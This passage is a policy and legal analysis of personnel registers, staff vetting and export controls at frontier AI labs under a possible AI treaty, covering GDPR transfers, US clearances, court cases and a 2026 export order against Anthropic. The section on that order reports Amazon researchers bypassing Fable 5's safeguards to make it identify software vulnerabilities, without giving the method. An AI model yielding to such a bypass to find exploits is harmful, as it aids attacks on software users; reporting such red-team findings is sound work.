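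Storage limitation means deleting data once the purpose no longer requires it. Inspectors have a reason to keep old entries, because evidence of a secret project might emerge years later and they would want to know who had worked together. The court accepted five years of storage for passengers who had left Canada if objective evidence suggested that they posed a risk. Old records also increase the damage from a breach. In the OPM case, anyone who had undergone a background investigation since 2000 was very likely to be among the victims.

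Article 35 of the GDPR would require an impact assessment before anyone starts such a register. This is a written analysis of the need for the data, the risks to people and the safeguards. EU guidance treats systematic monitoring and employees' weak position as signs of high risk. A government drafting the law would also have to consult its data protection regulator. The assessment would be the place to explain why monitoring chips instead of people, or listing fewer people, would not be enough.

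### Sending entries abroad

Chapter V of the GDPR applies an additional test when personal data leaves the EU or goes to an international organisation. The simplest way to meet it is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that the recipient's data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. In 2025 the Commission adopted its first adequacy decision for an international organisation, the European Patent Organisation, so an AI verification body could in principle obtain one. Without a decision, the sender needs safeguards such as a binding agreement between public authorities that gives people enforceable rights.

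These safeguards have to work in practice. In *Schrems II* (2020), the Court of Justice struck down the adequacy decision for certified US companies because US intelligence agencies could collect more data than was strictly necessary and Europeans had no effective way to challenge them in court. Companies could still use standard contracts, but they had to check whether the recipient country's laws would let the recipient honour them. The EU approved a replacement arrangement in 2023, and its General Court upheld it in 2025. It covers transfers to certified companies, so the Paris office might use it to send staff records to its American parent, but could not use it to send them to a US government inspectorate.

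Transfers to China would be even harder. In 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, partly because the company had not shown that European data had protection equivalent to the EU's when staff accessed it from China. In April 2026 the European Parliament consented to passenger-data agreements with Norway and Iceland, but both countries already apply the GDPR.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its draft as a bilateral agreement between the United States and China. If France and the EU did not join, the Paris office could not cite the treaty as a reason to send any data. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's demand for data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement with the EU or a member state, although another provision of Chapter V might still allow the transfer.

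Joining would not solve the problem of onward sharing. The CJEU held that Canada could pass passenger data to another country only if that country had an equivalent agreement with the EU or an adequacy decision. A verification body that showed its register to an Executive Council including China and Russia would need such an agreement or decision for each of them. It could avoid this by leaving out names and giving the Council only its findings, such as "the Paris lab has complied".

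Article 49 allows some transfers without an adequacy decision or safeguards, including those necessary for "important reasons of public interest" that EU or national law recognises. Examples in the GDPR's preamble include exchanges between tax or competition authorities and contact tracing during an epidemic. The European Data Protection Board said in its 2018 guidelines that a cooperation treaty can help show such an interest, but that exceptions must not become the rule. Article 49 might therefore allow sending one suspected violator's file, but probably not a quarterly list of 250 people. The London office would face a slightly looser test, since the question under UK law is now whether protection abroad is "materially lower" than at home.

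The EU's new passenger data agreement with Canada shows how a drafter can respond to these objections. The *Agreement between Canada and the European Union* (2025), published in the EU's Official Journal, requires Canada to delete sensitive data, mask names within 30 days, log every use and normally destroy records after five years. Canada must keep protecting the data even if the agreement ends, which would matter greatly for an AI treaty that a rival might leave. But the agreement still lists "Other Supplementary Information", which was part of the free-text field that the court rejected, so copying the whole text would be risky.

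Replacing the agreement also took a long time. The parties signed the new one in October 2024, seven years after the ruling, and Canada had not yet ratified it when the EU finished its own procedures in April 2025, as Wahl reported in *Council Concluded EU-Canada PNR Agreement*. A year later, the EU's legal database still showed no date of entry into force. Such a delay would defeat the purpose of an AI agreement meant to stop dangerous research quickly.

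### Registers that reveal less

The lab could report numbers instead of names, for example that 40 of its 250 people in Paris work on training methods. Counts are generally not personal data, unless a group is so small that readers can tell who is in it. Inspectors could compare the counts with the number of desks or payroll totals, but they couldn't use them to choose people to interview or notice that a leading expert had been replaced by a junior one. As a supplement, Scher suggests having at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign a statement that no restricted research is under way, which needs no register. He expects this to be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent violator.

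Pseudonymous identifiers would preserve more information. A national office would give each researcher a code that stayed with her when she changed jobs, and inspectors would see only the code. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that pseudonymized data is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. But AI research is a small field, and a code attached to "Paris, training methods, joined from a London lab in March" may identify a researcher as easily as her name would.

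Inspectors also need to know that each code belongs to a real person doing the stated job. They could pick codes at random and meet the people assigned to them. If 12 of the 250 Paris entries were false, a random check of 30 entries would find at least one false entry about 79 percent of the time. The check would not find researchers the lab had left out.

A third option is to keep the named list in France and show inspectors individual entries on request. This resembles Scher's proposal that companies keep records and disclose them when inspectors ask. He considers that more palatable than embedding auditors but weaker as evidence. Keeping the list at home would also suit the United States, which generally excludes personnel data from chemical weapons inspections. The main drawback is that a dishonest government could alter an entry before showing it, or refuse to show it.

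Cryptography could prevent the alteration. Each month the French office would send the verification body a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code computed from its contents. If anyone later changed the list, the code would no longer match. Scher suggests a similar signed ledger for companies' software. A fingerprint cannot show that the original list was complete, so inspectors would still need whistleblowers and visits. This combination seems the best compromise for checking private companies, though it would do little to rule out a secret government project.

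### Two versions of one entry

Suppose the register includes Camille Roux, a fictional researcher who works on training methods in the Paris office. The narrower version below would let an inspector confirm her job and select her for an interview. The inspector would have to give an independent reviewer a reason before reconstructing her career or contacts. The two-year expiry is an example, and drafters would have to justify whatever period they chose.

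| Field | Likely to fail review | Likely to survive | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "AI safety and related matters" | Checking that the Paris lab does no restricted research | Purpose limitation |
| Identity | Name, birth date, passport number, photograph | Name and register number | Inspectors can check her identity in person |
| Contact details | "All available contact information" | The lab's compliance office | The CJEU rejected this wording |
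| Employment | Full job history, salary and appraisals | Employer, site, role and start date | Minimisation |
| Research | Every project and collaborator | One category from a list in the treaty | Minimisation, and protection of trade secrets |
| Nationality | Citizenship and birthplace | No entry | The ban applies to her whatever her passport |
| Location | Phone location and trips | Usual workplace | Constant tracking exceeds the purpose |
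| Risk | Automated loyalty score | No entry | High risk of error |
| Remarks | Interview notes and political views | No such field | Vague and likely to contain sensitive data |
| Access | Every treaty member | French office and named inspectors, with independent approval for special searches | Purpose limitation and transfer rules |
| Notice to her | None | A copy when listed, and later notice of special searches | She needs to know in order to correct or challenge it |
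| Expiry | None | Two years after she leaves the role, unless specific evidence justifies longer | Storage limitation |

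## Vetting researchers before they get access

Vetting is more intrusive than listing researchers on a register, which doesn't stop them from working. Officials or employers investigate researchers first and may refuse them access to a model, a building or the job itself. Proposals for vetting at AI labs borrow heavily from the US security clearance system.

### How a US clearance works

A federal agency, or a contractor with classified work, has to sponsor anyone who wants a clearance. The applicant then completes Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, arrests, drug use and mental health, mostly over the past seven to ten years. The government is replacing it and two shorter forms with a single questionnaire, but collected only a little over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, according to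 the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform.

Investigators check an applicant's answers more thoroughly for some jobs than for others. Of the five traditional tiers of investigation, the first covers low-risk posts, the third covers Secret clearances and the fifth covers Top Secret. The second and fourth cover "public trust" jobs, whose holders could damage confidence in the government without affecting national security. Investigators rely mostly on records for a Secret clearance, but for Top Secret they also interview the applicant and people who know her. The government is merging the five tiers into three, for low, moderate and high risk.

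An official called an adjudicator then decides whether to trust her, using Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or *SEAD 4*. The directive also covers contractors and grantees who need access to classified information. The law firm Compass Rose Legal Group lists its 13 guidelines, which include allegiance, foreign influence, money, sexual behavior, alcohol and use of computers. RAND explains that adjudicators consider the whole person and that no single problem disqualifies anyone automatically, but that adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. An applicant who is repaying a medical debt would therefore usually do better than one who hid a smaller gambling debt.

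Officials used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years. They now rely on continuous vetting, which alerts security staff to new information, such as an arrest reported by the FBI. It had enrolled about four million clearance holders by December 2024, according to Defense One (2025). Cleared contractor staff must also update their questionnaire every five years, under *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles most clearances.

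These alerts have their own investigation backlog, which grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). ClearanceJobs reported that an open alert can stop an employee from moving to a new project, and that contractors told DCSA they have no reliable timetable for resolving one.

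New contractor staff wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance and 197 days for a Secret one. In both cases the adjudicator's decision takes longer than the investigation. About 80 percent of everyone the government vets can start work earlier, on a preliminary decision based on fingerprints and a few quick checks. All these figures may be unreliable, because *What DCSA Actually Does*, a recruitment company's guide, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate.

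### How much of this a private lab could copy

Citizenship would be a bigger obstacle than vetting capacity to requiring clearances for AI researchers. Adding all 5,000 technical staff at the top companies would increase enrollment in continuous vetting by about 0.1 percent. But only US citizens can normally hold a clearance. If foreign nationals make up the same share of the invented lab's San Francisco office as of the whole lab, the requirement would exclude about 240 of the office's 600 researchers.

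Clearance vetting is also a poor way to predict whether someone would do restricted research. The guidelines help officials judge whether a person might leak secrets or yield to blackmail, which is useful for protecting model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. But a discreet engineer with no debts and a clean record might be just the person a company would choose for a secret project.

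A private employer in California could not lawfully apply all 13 guidelines. State and federal employment laws protect much of the information applicants give on an SF-86, though some of the state rules exempt jobs that require a federal clearance.

| Clearance guideline | Could the San Francisco office apply it? |
|---|---|
| Personal conduct, handling of protected information, use of computers | Yes, from references and its own records |
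| Outside activities | Yes for conflicts of interest, no for lawful politics |
| Financial considerations | Credit reports only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets |
| Criminal conduct | Convictions, after a conditional job offer and with an individual assessment |
| Alcohol and drugs | Some testing, but no questions to applicants about past cannabis use |
| Psychological conditions | For current staff, only if job-related and necessary |
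| Sexual behavior | Almost never |
| Allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference | Only with great care, because of the risk of political or national-origin discrimination |

Some US laws require federal checks on private workers who never see classified information. Scientists who handle the most dangerous pathogens, including those at private laboratories, need federal approval after an FBI check. The FBI looks for disqualifying facts from a fixed list, such as a serious criminal conviction, and does not judge the person's character. This is a better precedent for AI labs than a security clearance, because scientists can read the list and see whether anything on it disqualifies them.

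Airport workers also undergo federal checks, but Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, reports that the Transportation Security Administration failed to enforce its screening rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months after a disqualifying notice. An AI lab would have the same weakness if it vetted people carefully but didn't cancel the passwords of those it later disqualified.

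### NASA v. Nelson

The leading US case on vetting people without access to secrets began at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in Pasadena, which developed and ran most US unmanned space missions. NASA owns the laboratory, but the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) operates it under contract and employs its staff. For decades the government ran standard background checks on civil servants but had no general rule requiring them for contractors. A 2004 presidential directive, prompted by the 9/11 Commission, extended the checks to contractors with long-term access to federal buildings.

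NASA added the background check requirement to its contract with Caltech in 2007. Employees who did not complete the check by October would lose access to the laboratory and face dismissal. Twenty-eight employees sued. They all held posts the government classed as "non-sensitive". Many had worked at the laboratory for decades, and one had helped design the trajectories of the Apollo moon landings.

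They objected to parts of two forms. The first, similar to the SF-86 but much shorter, asked whether they had used illegal drugs in the past year and, if so, whether they had received treatment or counseling. The second asked their references and former landlords for any "adverse information" about matters such as their finances, mental stability and "general behavior or conduct". A federal appeals court found that the treatment question and the open-ended questions on the second form were probably unconstitutional.

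In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, with Justice Elena Kagan not taking part. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects informational privacy, an interest in not having to disclose personal matters. It held that the checks did not violate any such right. One reason was that the government was managing its own operations, not regulating the public. The employees' contracts with Caltech made no difference, because the employees did the same work as civil servants.

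Alito also wrote that the government's questions only had to be reasonable, rejecting the argument that it had to show they were necessary or the least intrusive available. Officials used the treatment question to give credit to people dealing with a drug problem, and private employers commonly ask open-ended questions about job applicants. The Privacy Act also limited who could see the answers. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed with the result but wrote that there is no constitutional right to informational privacy.

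The AI lab's researchers could distinguish their case from *NASA v. Nelson* because the government does not own their lab, and a law that made vetting a condition of working there would regulate the public. But this might help them less than it seems, because the state was also regulating the public in *Whalen v. Roe*, the case about New York's prescription database, and the Court did not make it prove necessity either. A better argument is that researchers on work visas would lack the protection of the Privacy Act, which the justices relied on in *Nelson*.

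Questions about beliefs would be easier to challenge. In *Schneider v. Smith* (1968), the Coast Guard had refused to process a ship's engineer's application to work on merchant vessels until he answered questions about his political views and associations. The Supreme Court held that a law allowing the president to protect ships from sabotage did not authorize this screening. A statute that only told an agency to "secure" frontier AI might not authorize vetting either, so Congress would have to authorize it expressly and exclude questions about politics.

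### Leander v. Sweden

In 1979 Torsten Leander, a Swedish carpenter who had once belonged to a communist party, took a temporary job at a naval museum next to a restricted military base. The navy turned him away after checking secret police files and would not tell him what was in them.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Leander in *Leander v. Sweden* (1987). It accepted that storing and passing on information about him, without letting him answer it, interfered with his private life. But Sweden had published its rules for vetting, and the court gives governments wide discretion over who may hold sensitive posts. The court also relied on independent safeguards. Members of parliament sat on the police board that approved the release of information, and other officials could examine complaints. Sweden therefore didn't have to show Leander his file.

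Ten years later the Swedish government admitted that it had never had good reason to treat Leander as a security risk, and paid him 400,000 kronor. The oversight that the court had accepted had failed to catch the mistake, and Leander could not correct his file because he had never seen it.

European governments can still rely on the *Leander* ruling to defend secret checks for a few sensitive posts. It gives much less support to vetting a whole profession, because Leander's job was with the state and beside a naval base. The European Court of Human Rights has also become stricter about old files. In *Segerstedt-Wiberg v. Sweden* (2006), it found that Sweden had violated four people's rights by keeping decades-old information about their political activities.

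France already has a system that could cover part of the lab's Paris office. Some public and private laboratories contain "restricted regime zones", which protect research with military or economic value. Researchers need permission to enter these zones, granted after a ministry check, even if nothing inside is classified. Designating a room that holds model weights would be much easier to defend than designating the whole office.

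### Japan's law of 2024

Japan passed a law on critical economic security information in May 2024, and it took effect a year later. It extends clearances to private staff who handle certain government information about infrastructure and supply chains. A company must first sign a contract with the government. Officials then investigate the employees who need access, checking for ties to hostile activity and reviewing their criminal record, past handling of information, drug use, mental health, alcohol use and finances. They also collect the names, nationalities and addresses of close relatives. A clearance lasts up to ten years.

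The government may not start vetting an employee without her consent. If she refuses or fails, her employer learns this but not the personal information behind the decision. Neither the government nor the company may use the result, or her refusal, for any purpose other than protecting secret information. A manager may keep her off the secret project but should not dismiss her or cut her pay for refusing.

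An employee who refuses vetting can still do other work, but an engineer whose whole team moves to a secret project may feel she has little choice. If she refused and later missed a promotion, she would struggle to prove why. The law would also do little to protect an AI lab's own models, since it applies to information that the government has designated and shares with companies. Its limits on the use of vetting results are still worth copying. A US or European law could let a lab use vetting to control access to weights, but forbid it to consult the result when deciding pay or redundancies.

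### The dispute over vetting at AI labs

American officials have begun to offer labs help with vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave defense and intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible form of help. The memorandum directs only agencies, so it cannot require a lab to take part or override state law.

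In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published by Just Security in July 2026, Khawam and Schnabel suggest how labs could use this help. They focus mainly on foreign employees, whose access to some technology already requires an export license. For most staff, labs would check only immigration status and government watch lists. Staff who use unreleased models, or test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities, would answer questions about their continuing contacts with certain countries. The few who could copy model weights or disable safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire, an assessment based on parts of SEAD 4, and continuous vetting.

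Grading the checks by access is sensible, and a lab could apply the same grades to its American staff. It also fits the European proportionality test, since only the people who could do the most damage face the most intrusive questions. However, a check at hiring has limited value, no matter how thorough it is. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer later convicted of stealing AI chip secrets, joined the company in 2019 and started copying files in 2022. Vetting him again when his access or outside interests changed would have had a better chance of finding something.

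California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act complicates the deeper checks. It applies when an employer hires an outside firm to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and let them request a copy of the report. If the employer breaks these rules, the person can sue for their losses or $10,000, whichever is greater.

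Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which fights economic espionage, wants Congress to override the act. In his *Written Testimony* to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lyons (2026) says that the act in effect prevents counterintelligence assessments, because a job candidate should not see one. He would give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign influence and make such checks compulsory for federal contractors and grant recipients.

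Disclosing a report might expose an informant or warn someone working for a foreign service that the company suspects her. But Lyons overstates how much the act prevents. The act requires disclosure and permission for routine checks, though it exempts reports that an employer orders because it suspects a particular employee of misconduct. It also doesn't stop a lab from asking its own staff about their outside jobs and foreign funding. Overriding it would still leave the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires an employer to get the person's permission for a report and provide a copy before acting on it.

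Giving researchers a copy of the report matters because most of the people a check flags will be innocent. Suppose one of the 600 researchers in San Francisco is a spy, and a check catches 90 percent of spies but wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It would probably catch the spy, but it would also flag about 12 innocent people. Some might share a name with a suspect or have an old link that the investigator misunderstood, which they cannot explain without seeing the report. Even the government lets people request their background-check records and ask for corrections, although it can withhold some of the contents.

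Khawam and Schnabel offer two narrower solutions. The government could keep the sensitive findings and give the lab only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override specific procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Giving the lab only a recommendation would keep intelligence out of company files, but neither the researcher nor her manager could examine the decision. If the lab always followed the recommendation, she could also argue that the government had made the decision, for much the same reasons as in *Skinner* and *Stein*. Overriding procedures is easier to justify if the law withholds only the parts of a report that would expose a source and gives her a summary of the rest.

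### Automated vetting

Governments are automating vetting because they have too few people to do it. A Pentagon watchdog found that two staff members were overseeing checks on 27,000 research awards for ties to China and other adversaries. Sternstein (2026) reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* that the Pentagon now plans to have computers screen the professors it funds, including AI researchers.

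Software can easily find that a professor has written a paper with someone in Beijing. It is worse at determining whether the paper was ordinary open science. Under Pentagon rules, co-authorship alone is not enough to deny funding. Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of scientists of Chinese descent. Nearly all the charges were later dropped. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, told Sternstein that such tools should support human analysts, who have to judge context and intent.

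The clearance system already uses automation, mostly for easy cases. The Performance Accountability Council reports that by June 2026, 39 agencies used a service that decides less complex cases without manual review. DCSA also uses AI for small decisions that then go to a person (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). A lab could safely follow this pattern by letting software approve clean files and sending every doubtful one to a trained reviewer. Letting the same software reject people would be far riskier, because its mistakes might go unnoticed.

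European law would forbid some automated vetting. Article 22 of the GDPR generally bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for decisions necessary for a contract, and for decisions authorized by laws that include safeguards. A company can't avoid the rule by buying a score from someone else. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. If the Paris office refused access to everyone whom a contractor's software rated "high risk", it would probably break the rule even if a manager signed each refusal.

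The UK relaxed its version of the rule in 2025. Companies can now make more decisions automatically if they tell the person and let her contest the decision with a human, but not when they rely on the new "recognized legitimate interests" basis. In California, privacy regulations will apply from January 2027 to software that replaces human judgment in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Companies will have to notify people in advance and, with exceptions, let them opt out.

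### Sorting the San Francisco staff

Suppose that 420 of the lab's 600 researchers in San Francisco work on released models, products and small experiments. Another 140 use unreleased models, launch large training runs or test for dangerous abilities. The remaining 40 could copy a complete set of weights, switch off a model's safeguards or alter the logs that inspectors rely on. The checks below apply to both citizens and foreigners, and a separate process covers any export-license rules.

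| Access | Staff | Check before access | What the lab should not ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models and small experiments | 420 | Identity, right to work and government watch lists | Credit report, criminal record, foreign contacts |
| Unreleased models, large training runs and dangerous-ability tests | 140 | The same, plus past jobs, relevant convictions, outside work and foreign funding | Credit report, relatives' details, medical history |
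| Copying weights, disabling safeguards or altering logs | 40 | The same, plus interviews with references, a credit report and questions about pressure from any government or rival company | Political views, sexual behavior, past cannabis use |

The lab could run the first check itself in a day or two. For the middle group, it would need a reviewer who can tell a paid post at a foreign university from an old friendship. The lab should complete the top check before granting access, because it cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. If that check took as long as a Top Secret clearance, a new engineer would spend eight months on other work, so the lab would want to vet likely candidates before it needed them.

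Researchers who moved from products to the weights team would undergo the top check when they moved. The 40 people would update their answers every year and report any new outside interests between updates. The lab could not copy the government's continuous vetting in full, because private employers generally cannot get the FBI's arrest alerts unless a law allows it, and California restricts the use of arrests that did not lead to a conviction.

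The lab can also reduce the number of people it has to vet. It could change its systems so that copying the weights requires a second person's approval, which only 15 people can give. It could then move the other 25 to the middle group and stop asking for their credit reports.

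## Applying different rules to foreign nationals

A company can apply the same checks to citizens and foreigners who have the same access, but US export law treats the two groups differently. It restricts what a company may show or tell some of its foreign staff, even inside its own office. Discrimination law limits how far a company may go beyond those restrictions, and employers have paid penalties for applying export restrictions to people not covered by them.

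A ban on restricted research would apply to everyone, regardless of nationality. Nationality matters more to governments that fear theft, because an employee with ties to a rival state might give that state a model or method.

### How the deemed-export rule works

The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and know-how that could also serve military purposes. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the rules treat the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export." Citizens, green-card holders, refugees and people granted asylum are not foreign persons, so the rule mostly affects staff on temporary visas.

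If an engineer in San Francisco explains a controlled method for making advanced chips to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, her explanation counts as an export to China. It would not count as an export if the colleague had a green card.

A release happens when someone inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology behind it, or when people exchange the technology in speech or writing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By this reasoning, letting a researcher work directly with a model's weights is probably a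 release, but letting a researcher only type questions into the model probably is not.

The EAR classify people by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

Published information, including papers and code that anyone can obtain without restriction, is exempt from the license requirement. Fundamental research is also exempt. This means scientific work whose results the researchers intend to publish and for which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions on publication. Most university research qualifies, but much of a frontier lab's research does not because the lab keeps its methods secret. An AI agreement could accidentally narrow the exemption if it made academics submit their results to a verification body before publication. Their work might then not count as fundamental research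 until the body released it, and universities would have to check whether foreign students needed licenses to take part.

The rule has limited effect on AI labs because the control list covers little of what they do. The list includes technology for making advanced chips, but no category in force covers the weights of a language model. The Biden administration created one in January 2025, but four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce that category. Even so, a model's answers can contain controlled information. Khawam and Schnabel, the Just Security contributors who proposed vetting by level of access, warn that an employee who tests an unreleased model for biological-weapon or hacking abilities might receive such information.

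### Licenses and technology control plans

Employers often face the export rules before a foreign researcher starts work. When a company petitions for an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, it must certify whether the researcher's work will require an export license. To determine this, the company finds the control-list entry that covers the technology and checks whether that entry requires a license for the researcher's country.

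Some exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive controlled technology without a license, but Khawam and Schnabel point out that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, the largest group of elite AI researchers trained abroad. The company must apply for a license for each of them. It describes the job and the technology and attaches the researcher's résumé, which officials examine for signs that she might pass the technology on. The Commerce Department usually consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. An executive order gives them 90 days to decide in principle, not counting time the company spends answering questions. Until they decide, the company has to keep the researcher away from the controlled technology.

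The company does this through a technology control plan. Commerce Department guidance lists six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Under the plan, the San Francisco office might keep the chip designs in a separate code repository, open it only to named employees, and check the access list every month. A good plan also specifies which technology each person may not see, leaving them free to do everything else.

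AI labs would also need an unusual kind of record, a log of what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. Khawam and Schnabel recommend this because a record of who opened which file is enough when the controlled information sits in files, but an internal model can generate controlled information on request. The logs would help a lab detect and report violations, but they would also turn a plan aimed at a few foreign employees into a system for recording almost everyone's work.

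### The military rules and section 126.18

The State Department runs a stricter system for weapons and related technical data, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These rules count every citizenship a person has ever held, so they would treat the Iranian-born Canadian as both Canadian and Iranian. The policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals. A lab cannot always predict whether a model's answer will contain military data. Khawam and Schnabel think the lab may therefore have to keep some employees out of tests designed to elicit weapons information, but they don't think it needs to keep those employees away from the model altogether.

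Until 2011, ITAR required foreign defense companies that received American technical data to keep it from employees with certain other nationalities unless they had specific approval. A Canadian manufacturer had to do this even if Canadian law forbade it to treat those employees differently. The State Department responded with section 126.18, which lets a company outside the United States share unclassified data with a regular employee who has another nationality, if the country where the company operates has given her a security clearance or if the company screens her for "substantive contacts" with embargoed countries.

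Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, a home or salary there, and business ties. Under the section, nationality does not by itself prohibit access, but it presumes that an employee with substantive contacts might pass on the data, unless the State Department decides otherwise. The company must also have a security plan and keep its screening records for five years. The EAR have a similar option for companies abroad.

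In practice, screening for foreign contacts affects people from some countries more than others. A researcher who grew up in Shanghai will probably phone and visit her parents there, while a colleague from Brussels has no similar reason to contact people in China. But the researcher can explain or change her contacts, and an employee who left China as a child may have none. A rule based on passports alone ignores these differences. Screening for contacts also gives the employer a reason to look at conduct that bears on the risk.

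Section 126.18 does not help US companies with foreign staff inside the United States. The companies would still need a license to share military data with those staff. Khawam and Schnabel suggest the section as a model for AI labs, not as an exemption the labs could claim.

### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the deemed-export rule to access to an AI model for the first time. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was used by a small group of cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's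 Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 12. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes his demand that the company get a license before any export of either of two AI models, "including deemed export", to any destination or any foreign person "wherever located". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so that evening it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

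The government gave two kinds of reasons. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that the bypass could turn Fable into a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. In its later tests, even its small Haiku 4.5 model reproduced the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

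Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The EAR also let the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a license when an export might reach military intelligence in certain countries. The department sends these "is informed" letters privately, without public rulemaking. It had often used them for chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

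Most legal objections concerned whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. A user sends a question and receives an answer, and the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January 2026 to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The department could answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But Harvard Law Review compares this with reconstructing source code from object code, which the rules don't treat as a release.

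The government had a better argument for restricting employees who handled the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warns that a control on weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaws that worried the government. The letter also went further than the government's argument allows, because the military-intelligence power refers to particular countries, while the letter covered Anthropic engineers from Canada or France just as it covered those from China.

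Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also objected to the order, asking in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether Lutnick had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act prescribes for identifying emerging technologies. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order.

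Lutnick eased the restriction three days later. He allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his exemption for foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. The exemption did not mention Fable 5, so on paper Anthropic's foreign staff could now use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a license for Fable 5.

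Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

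None of those commitments concerned the nationality or vetting of Anthropic's staff. The foreign employees seem to have lost access because the deemed-export rule was the tool available, not because anyone had identified a risk from them. The withdrawal also left the legal questions unresolved, so another lab could receive a similar letter without knowing whether a court would uphold it.

### Proposals to exclude foreign staff

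Just Security, citing The Information, reports that some officials had wanted to go further before the June order. They floated barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of that month's executive order on AI.

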